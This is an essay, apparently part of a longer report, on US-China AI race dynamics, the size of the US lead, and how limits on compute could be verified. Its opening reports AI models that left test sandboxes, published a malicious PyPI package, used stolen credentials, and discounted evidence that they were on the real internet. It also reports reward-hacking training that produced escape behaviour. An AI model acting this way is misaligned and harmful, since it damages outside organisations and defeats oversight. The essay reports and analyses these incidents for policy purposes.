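In a study of its own accidents, Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

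Someone could leave an internet connection open by mistake even if the world had only one AI company. The models' behaviour afterwards is harder to explain. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

There is better evidence of haste at Anthropic than at OpenAI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that by the spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, "faster than our systems could vet them". It froze changes to them for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% for problems, including tasks that rewarded cheating, but some flawed environments still got through.

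Anthropic suspected that these flaws had contributed to the accidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much.

The experiment shows that careless training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused these accidents. Anthropic's later study found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training. Anthropic does not explain why it was making environments so quickly, and the post does not mention China. Competition with OpenAI is a likely reason for the speed, but demand from customers could have had the same effect.

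Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Race pressure could explain why three competitors had similar accidents within a few months, but so could similar training methods and tests.

### Pauses that needed no agreement

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18th, its largest planned training run and much of the work on its next model, Astra, were still on hold. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. It had stopped its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring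 and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Both companies paused without waiting for a law or for China, so a company can sometimes slow down alone. But this was an easy test. The pauses were short, covered only part of each company's work, and happened at about the same time, so neither company gave the other much of an advantage. They also followed embarrassing accidents, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend.

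Gizmodo called the pauses and appeals for global standards "words in the wind" while market competition remains the main force steering the industry. That is too harsh on the pauses, which OpenAI says caused great cost and delay to its research. The criticism is fairer to the appeals, because a company can call for joint restraint without giving anything up.

Anthropic's change of policy six months earlier is clearer evidence of race pressure. The company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24th, dropped that promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem: if Anthropic slowed down while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead, and the world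 might be no safer. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic itself gave competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment, though this may have been a convenient reason. The argument applied to every frontier developer, not just those in China, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. If all the Chinese laboratories had closed in January, Anthropic would still have faced competition from OpenAI and Google.

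Anthropic then paused some of its training in the summer anyway. So the company might still stop without the promise, but outsiders could no longer count on it to do so when stopping was expensive.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about competitive pressure among American companies, which an American law could reduce by slowing all of them at once. Rivalry with China probably adds to this pressure mainly indirectly, because politicians such as Speaker Johnson cite it as a reason not to pass such a law. The rivalry would also matter more if American companies slowed down together, because China would then be the main competitor that hadn't slowed down.

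### How long the lead is

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Later estimates vary just as much. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The magazine thinks the gap could now reach nine months.

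None of these figures fully measures the gap between the two countries. Some open-weight models aren't Chinese, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed. Cyber tasks cover only one kind of ability. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models are especially disappointing at cybersecurity, so the gap there may be wider than in other areas.

Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies haven't released. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one of these, as was an Anthropic research model about as capable as Mythos 5. If American companies are further ahead in unreleased models than in public ones, the usual estimates of their lead are too low.

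News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall in performance at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. Yet on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model scores 47 and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28%. New American models and the choice of tests may each explain some of the difference.

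A percentage shortfall also can't be converted into a length of time without knowing how fast the best score is rising. A 6% shortfall is a lag of about six months if the best score rises by 1% a month, but about three months if it rises by 2%.

Even a good estimate of the lead in months measures only past progress. A four-month lag means that four months ago the leader had a system as good as the follower's best one today. The follower might need more than four months to catch up if it relies on copying the leader, or less if it gets more chips. China is spending heavily, though much less than the United States. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's projections that AI investment in 2026 will be $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States.

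In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), doubts that China could speed up much during an American pause. Qian argues that China's supposed advantages would make little difference in so short a time. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into computing.

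AI researchers aren't returning to China quickly either. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### Two weeks or two years

The table below works out what a complete American pause would do to the lead if China carried on at its usual speed.

| Lead at the start | After a two-week pause | After a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
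|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3½ months ahead | 8 months behind | 20 months behind |
| 7 months | 6½ months ahead | 5 months behind | 17 months behind |
| 9 months | 8½ months ahead | 3 months behind | 15 months behind |

Even the shortest of these leads is easily long enough for a pause like OpenAI's, but none is long enough for the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change this, because working at half speed for two years loses the same twelve months of progress as stopping for one.

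The longer pause works only if the follower slows down too. With a four-month lead and a one-year American pause, China would have to give up eight months of progress for the two countries to be level when the pause ends. It could stop for eight months or work at a third of its usual speed for the whole year. An agreement could cause this slowdown, but so could China's own fears about AI or a severe shortage of chips.

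Some safety measures use computing power rather than time, and the American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in time. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, applying OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead to all of it would still leave an advantage of nearly six to one. A country with that advantage can therefore do a lot of monitoring without being many months ahead.

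It is also unclear how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Qian asked people in Washington this question, and nobody had a clear answer. If the lead required is always larger than the current one, a longer lead will not produce more caution.

### What lengthens a lead

Export controls are the main American tool for slowing China down. They limited shipments of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap (BIS 2026).

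The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

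This is a serious restriction but not a complete ban. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will review applications case by case. A company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be enough for some experiments but awkward for training one large model.

There are early signs that a shortage of chips is slowing at least one Chinese developer. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and the chip controls may not last. Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer designs have overtaken them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures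 against the November rule, so using the controls to gain time could make China less willing to slow down voluntarily.

### What shortens a lead

Many people attribute much of China's recent progress to the distillation of American models, though several Chinese laboratories deny this. American companies are making distillation harder by blocking suspicious users and hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware assumes that these defences will hold Chinese developers back, and puts the American lead at nine months, compared with Mozilla's three to six. The nine-month estimate is little more than an informed guess.

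Theft of a finished model's parameters could be worse, because it would immediately eliminate the lead in that model. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to its models' parameters and now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures also make it harder for a model to escape, so they are useful whether the greater danger is China or loss of control. They may need constant improvement, since OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

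The November rule also removed an export control on model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This probably makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement and the government had never enforced the wider set of rules that included the control.

An American company that released its best model openly would give up its lead in that model just as quickly. Open releases by Chinese companies cause a different problem, because they give everyone else a model only a few months behind the American frontier without bringing China any closer to it. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed American model, defenders may have about four months to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it.

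### What would settle the two disputes

Investigators could test for race pressure by examining how companies made decisions as well as what their models did. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. If staff skipped checks because a rival was about to release a model, that would be strong evidence that competition contributed to the accidents. If the same mistakes were just as common in projects without deadlines, competition would look less important.

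The effect of Chinese competition would be harder to separate from that of American competition. If American companies don't spend more time on safety when China falls further behind, they are probably more worried about each other. A law that slowed every American company equally would be a better test, because most of the remaining race pressure would have to come from abroad.

Measuring the lead properly would require running the same tests on both countries' best models, including closed and unreleased ones, and neither country's companies are likely to allow that. But if Chinese releases fall steadily further behind over the next year, Chinese progress probably depended heavily on rented American chips and answers copied from American models, and the United States can lengthen its lead by cutting off both.

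But nobody knows how long a lead would have to be, because nobody knows how long it takes to make these systems safe. Researchers could specify in advance what results would convince them that a model is safe enough, and then measure how long it takes to get them. If the work takes weeks, as OpenAI's repairs did, the United States already has enough time. If it takes a year or two, the lead is too short even by the nine-month estimate.

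## Whether an agreement could be verified and would hold

If making AI safe takes a year or two, the United States would need China to slow down too, and would need to know that it had. Someone can therefore believe that safety requires cooperation and still oppose seeking an agreement if they think, as David Sacks does, that "we can't verify" it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), also warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same.

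Imperfect verification can still answer this objection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets the practical standard that warnings should be reliable and come before the cheating country has gained a meaningful advantage.

A limit on large training runs is probably the easiest serious promise to check, because such runs need a lot of specialised chips and electricity. Suppose the United States and China ban any run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, finishing a run of 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s.

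### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would first declare its large data centres, the chips in them and the work they do. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, that the known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would exploit whichever of these checks is weakest.

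New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. As Huawei and other Chinese companies make more of their own chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

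Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however. Epoch's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

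The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It has proposed Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China, and estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If one government held all of them and they were as good as H100s, it could complete the forbidden run in about 100 days. This is a worst case, since the missing chips would probably have many owners, but even a 98.5% success rate might not be enough.

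### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and distinctive cooling equipment helps identify large data centres in the images. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a detection program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

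A site large enough for the run of 10²⁷ calculations would be much easier to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, a site with 290,000 would draw about 380 MW. Analysts could look for that much power use on the electricity grid and for signs of it in satellite images.

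These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Inspectors would then rely more on spies, leaks and whistleblowers. These methods need no new technology, but they depend on somebody who knows about the site being willing to talk.

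### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what it does. Its operator might claim only to run finished models for customers while secretly training a new one. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inspectors could detect this rhythm with a power meter outside the operator's control, without reading any code.

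*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether AI training can be detected from a datacentre's power use. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and at least 87% within a day when the operator used the best disguise the researchers could find. In small-scale training, that disguise required two to four times as much computation to produce an equally good model.

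These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre with many chips. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. Even at the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the day-long test, inspectors monitoring 500 honest sites would get a false alarm about every two days. Unless inspectors could clear innocent operators quickly, both governments would soon ignore the warnings.

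Inspectors could also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days of training. If the operator declared only 2 × 10²⁵, it would have to explain what the chips did the rest of the time.

Checking a declared run in more detail would normally mean looking at the company's code and data, which no company would want to show a foreign inspector. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggest a way round this:

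1. During training, trusted equipment records a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from the program and data. It doesn't reveal them, but the company can't substitute different ones later without the mismatch showing.
2. The company later sends the real program and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier code and test whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by repeating part of it.
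4. The inspectors see only the results of the tests.

Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment. That is very hard with an advanced chip, because nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in simpler devices outside the chip, such as ones that record network traffic. They think such devices might take only months to develop, while adding new features to AI chips and deploying enough of them would take years.

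| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| Production and sales records | Who owns most chips | In use, with large gaps |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, but success is uncertain |
| Outside power meters | Undeclared training at a known site | Tested on simulated data |
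| Devices that record network traffic | Whether a site did only its declared work | Needs further research and development |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has done | Some features exist, but a system that could withstand a hostile government does not |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret code and data obey the rules | Proposal |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten gives a shorter estimate of one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably evade the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. Even on the shorter estimate, the technology could come too late to help prevent the disaster that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months.

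Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more.

### How long cheating would go unnoticed

Kimpson and colleagues' figure of one day applies only to a site that inspectors already monitor. No one seems to have published an estimate of how long it would take to find a secret site, although the argument about cheating depends heavily on that number.

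As a hypothetical example, if investigators had a 10% chance of finding a secret site in any given month, the site would have a 73% chance of staying hidden for three months but only an 8% chance of staying hidden for two years. Investigators would probably catch a long project but miss a short one, so a government that needed only one 100-day training run might take the risk.

Discovering a secret project would not by itself stop it. If the government that cheated refused to shut the project down, the other government would have to restart its own training, impose penalties or attack the site. It would be in a stronger position if the agreement had left its chips and engineers in place, because it could resume work quickly. If the agreement had required it to destroy its chips, its rival would gain much more by cheating.

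### A limit that loses its force

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training computation allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years a training run at the legal limit can produce a model that would take gᵗ times as many calculations to train today.

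In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper from MIRI, Rahman assumes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. This is based on 2024 research by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated that the computing power needed halves every 5 to 14 months, or falls by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Rahman assumes a factor of only 1.5 under a strict treaty that also restricts research.

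The table shows how this would affect the limit of 10²⁷ calculations. The second column gives the size of the training run that, three years from now, would produce a model as good as one trained with 10²⁷ calculations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent run after three years | H100s needed for 100 days | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (strict treaty) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 86,000 | 8.3 |
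| 1.8 times (Epoch, slow) | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 5.7 |
| 3 times (Epoch, middle) | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 3.1 |
| 5.3 times (Epoch, fast) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 2.0 |

At the middle estimate, a model that takes 290,000 chips today would take only about 10,000 in three years. Satellites stop being reliable for detecting sites at roughly that size. Better chips would make this happen sooner, because a smaller site using less power could do the same work.

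The two governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but at the middle estimate they would have to cut it by two-thirds each time, and inspections would cover more and more ordinary businesses and universities. They could instead start with a much lower limit. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban runs above 10²⁷ calculations, one would set the limit at 10²⁵, and MIRI's would set it at 10²⁴. But a run of 10²⁵ needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so satellites might miss such runs from the first day of the agreement.

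A limit on training runs can therefore gain only a few years, unless governments also slow research into efficiency. A limit on that research would be harder to check, since developing a new algorithm doesn't require a large building. A few years could still be enough for the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants.

### Promises that inspectors can hardly check

Other promises would be difficult to verify even now. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and in 2026 Bessent described a broader promise about military operations. To check either promise, foreign inspectors would need to examine the command systems that militaries guard most closely.

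Even inspectors who could examine a weapon's software might not be able to tell whether a person controls it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is technically in control but may do nothing except press a button. An army could also show inspectors a system that waits for human approval, then install different software after they leave. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still limited after five years of work.

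These promises can still be useful. Neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has its own reasons to comply. But the promises are poor evidence that the two countries could keep an agreement to stop training more powerful models, because either might expect to gain a great deal by cheating.

### Two arms control treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspectors visited bases, observed the destruction and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. Harack and colleagues say new approaches to verification helped make the treaty possible.

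The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the scale of the programme became clear in the West only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

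For several years, then, the Soviet government was destroying missiles while inspectors watched, and also breaking a treaty that had no inspections. This supports the view that inspections matter, but they weren't the only difference between the two cases. Missiles are easier to find than biological weapons, and Soviet leaders may have cared less about keeping them.

The INF Treaty didn't last, even though it provided for inspections until 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

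Frontier AI development, like missiles, is currently easier to detect than biological weapons, because large training runs need large sites and chips from a few suppliers. But those chips also have many legal uses. Under the INF Treaty, a single banned missile proved a violation, whereas an AI inspector would have to distinguish legal from illegal uses of the same chip. Biology poses a similar problem, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose commercial and defence secrets. Negotiators over AI would face the same objection, which makes verification methods that protect secrets important.

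AI differs from both cases in how quickly the task changes. The missiles banned in 1987 did not become 27 times easier to build by 1990, as an AI model might over three years. A country that cheated could also keep its gains, because it could hide copies of a finished model far more easily than a stock of missiles.

### Many small sites

Sceptics can argue that verification would fail even for a large training run. Rahman calculates that a determined developer could train a model above every existing or proposed limit by dividing the work among many sites, each too small to fall under the registration rules governments have considered. Satellites and power records would help little, and inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove what it was part of. If this is right, honest countries would obey the limit while the most dishonest one ignored it.

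Rahman's answer is to track the chips as well as the buildings. Dividing the work wastes computing power, so a cheater needs more chips in total, and a good registry would show that they were missing. Whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work would add to the risk of discovery, which grows the longer the project lasts. The calculations for the largest runs are also uncertain, because they extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Harack and colleagues assumed that such training would become practical and still concluded that governments could learn to verify rules on data centres.

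This works well for chips that haven't been made yet, but less well for those already missing. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate that a secret project might have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, without accounting for the chance that it is discovered. That would be enough for five simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ calculations each.

The advantage a country could gain from a secret project depends on how much open development continues under an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox argue that a secret project couldn't keep pace with the open projects that Plan A allows. Suppose a country has 10 million declared chips and hides another 100,000. If progress depended only on computing power, a year's work on the hidden chips would achieve less than four days' work on the declared ones. During a complete stop, however, any secret progress would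 be a gain over the other country. Imperfect verification is therefore more acceptable for a slowdown than for a long pause, though a secret project that discovered a much better algorithm could undermine either.

### A trial that could settle it

The United States and the Soviet Union tested verification methods together before relying on them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues say the experiment helped to advance arms control. The United States and China could likewise test methods for verifying an AI agreement together, without first agreeing to any limits.

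One part of the trial would take place at a working data centre in each country. The hosts would install the other side's meters and network devices, and a separate team would secretly start forbidden training runs on some days. The organisers would record how many runs the inspectors caught, how long it took them, how often they raised false alarms, and whether any trade secrets leaked.

The other part would measure how long it takes to find a hidden site. A third country could set up several sites of different sizes, some of them working together, and challenge American and Chinese analysts to find them. The trial would need many sites to be convincing, because even if the analysts found ten out of ten, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

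Both governments should say beforehand what result would satisfy them, such as finding nine in ten sites with 10,000 chips within three months. If the analysts did that well, the objection that a limit on large training runs can't be verified would be much weaker. If they kept missing sites big enough to train a dangerous model, sceptics would have good grounds to reject a long pause, even if they agreed that AI could not be safe without one.

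## How these beliefs shape what governments do

A joint trial of inspection methods could settle much of the argument about verification, but both governments would have to agree to hold one, and whether they do depends partly on what each expects of the other. A government that thinks its rival is racing has a reason to race too, and once it does, it confirms the rival's fears. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to feel safer make the other feel less safe.

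### When each side expects the other to race

An invented example shows how confident a cautious government might need to be before it pauses. Suppose each government scores the four possible outcomes like this:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like a joint pause best. If a government thinks the other will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p to it on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that sees a 60% chance of the other pausing will therefore race, even though it prefers a joint pause.

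Mistakes about the other side's beliefs can have the same result. Suppose the American government is 90% sure that Chinese leaders have these cautious preferences, but thinks those leaders see a 40% chance that Washington will race whatever happens. Chinese leaders with that suspicion would put p at 60% at most, so they would race. The American government can work this out, so it races too, despite thinking well of China's intentions. It would race even if Chinese leaders had no such suspicion.

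Something similar happened in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built a force to match.

American officials have already made doubtful claims about China and AI. On September 24th, 2026, before he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Trump was partly right, because Beijing has also rejected a slowdown,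 but a government can oppose a slowdown and still want safeguards.

Bessent made a clearer mistake in November, when he told CNBC that "any" AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). American AI agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

Each side also suspects the other of having weak rules. The commentator Scott Jennings wrongly claimed that China has no AI regulation at all. Chinese officials have raised concerns about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint. The Chinese concern is better founded, since American rules for these models are mostly voluntary.

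Some of the distrust rests on accurate beliefs, however. Most Chinese respondents in the Tsinghua survey thought the United States wanted to contain their country's development, and Washington does use chip controls to slow Chinese AI. Talks that correct false beliefs about a rival would still leave real conflicts of interest like this one.

Little evidence shows how much the language of an "AI race" adds to these fears. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, a message about staying ahead of China barely changed what Americans wanted. But the respondents were members of the public who read a short text in 2018, and officials in the other country are the more important audience. An official in Beijing who hears Trump say that "whoever wins" AI wins has some reason to conclude that the United States won't pause. Rendall and colleagues think an American rush could provoke China into a race it hasn't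 yet joined.

Nobody seems to have surveyed officials in both countries about what they think the other side believes. Researchers could ask American and Chinese officials whether they would accept a joint pause, and ask each group to guess how the other had answered. If many on both sides said yes but expected the other to say no, fear of the other's intentions would be a large part of the problem. Frank answers would be hard to get in Beijing, though retired officials might take part.

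### From Geneva to the White House

The two governments began discussing AI safety together in November 2023. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco two weeks later and agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's choice suggests that it saw the meeting partly as a way to manage relations with Washington.

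The delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. These descriptions show that both sides wanted to seem willing to keep talking, but not that they agreed on anything about AI.

In August 2024, China's foreign policy chief, Wang Yi, met the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), the Chinese account indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow. That round did not take place before Biden left office.

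Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Asia Society, looking ahead to the new dialogue that Trump and Xi had planned, called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far. Neither government probably had to give up much, since neither had said it wanted to let a computer make that decision.

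The official Geneva channel then lapsed with the change of administration in Washington. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI in Paris, but the United States refused. Unofficial contacts lasted longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua experts that depended on "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Both sides feared that AI could cause an escalation neither wanted.

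*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new government dialogue. But the two countries went more than two years without official talks on AI, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls "remarkable" given how fast the technology was changing.

### The September agreement

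The September summit in Washington produced the clearest agreement so far, because both governments published its terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Americans wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese wrote "in November 2026".

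The most obvious difference is that the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI", while the Chinese text still refers to AI. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. When asked about it, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This is a polite way of not agreeing. The dispute is trivial, but it shows why one government's account of a meeting is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

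The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Bessent suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The article also reports a Chinese call for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which Trump is very unlikely to accept.

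An incident channel could prevent a country from mistaking an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation, a danger the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua warns about. For example, if American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the Pentagon was attacking them. A prompt and believable call from Washington could stop them from retaliating.

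The governments haven't published rules for the channel, but outside experts have suggested some. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that the two sides use regularly and that carries only technical information. It would cover accidents, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, while the two governments would handle openly hostile acts by either state through other channels. That distinction may be hard to apply at first, since the most worrying incident would be one whose cause nobody yet knew.

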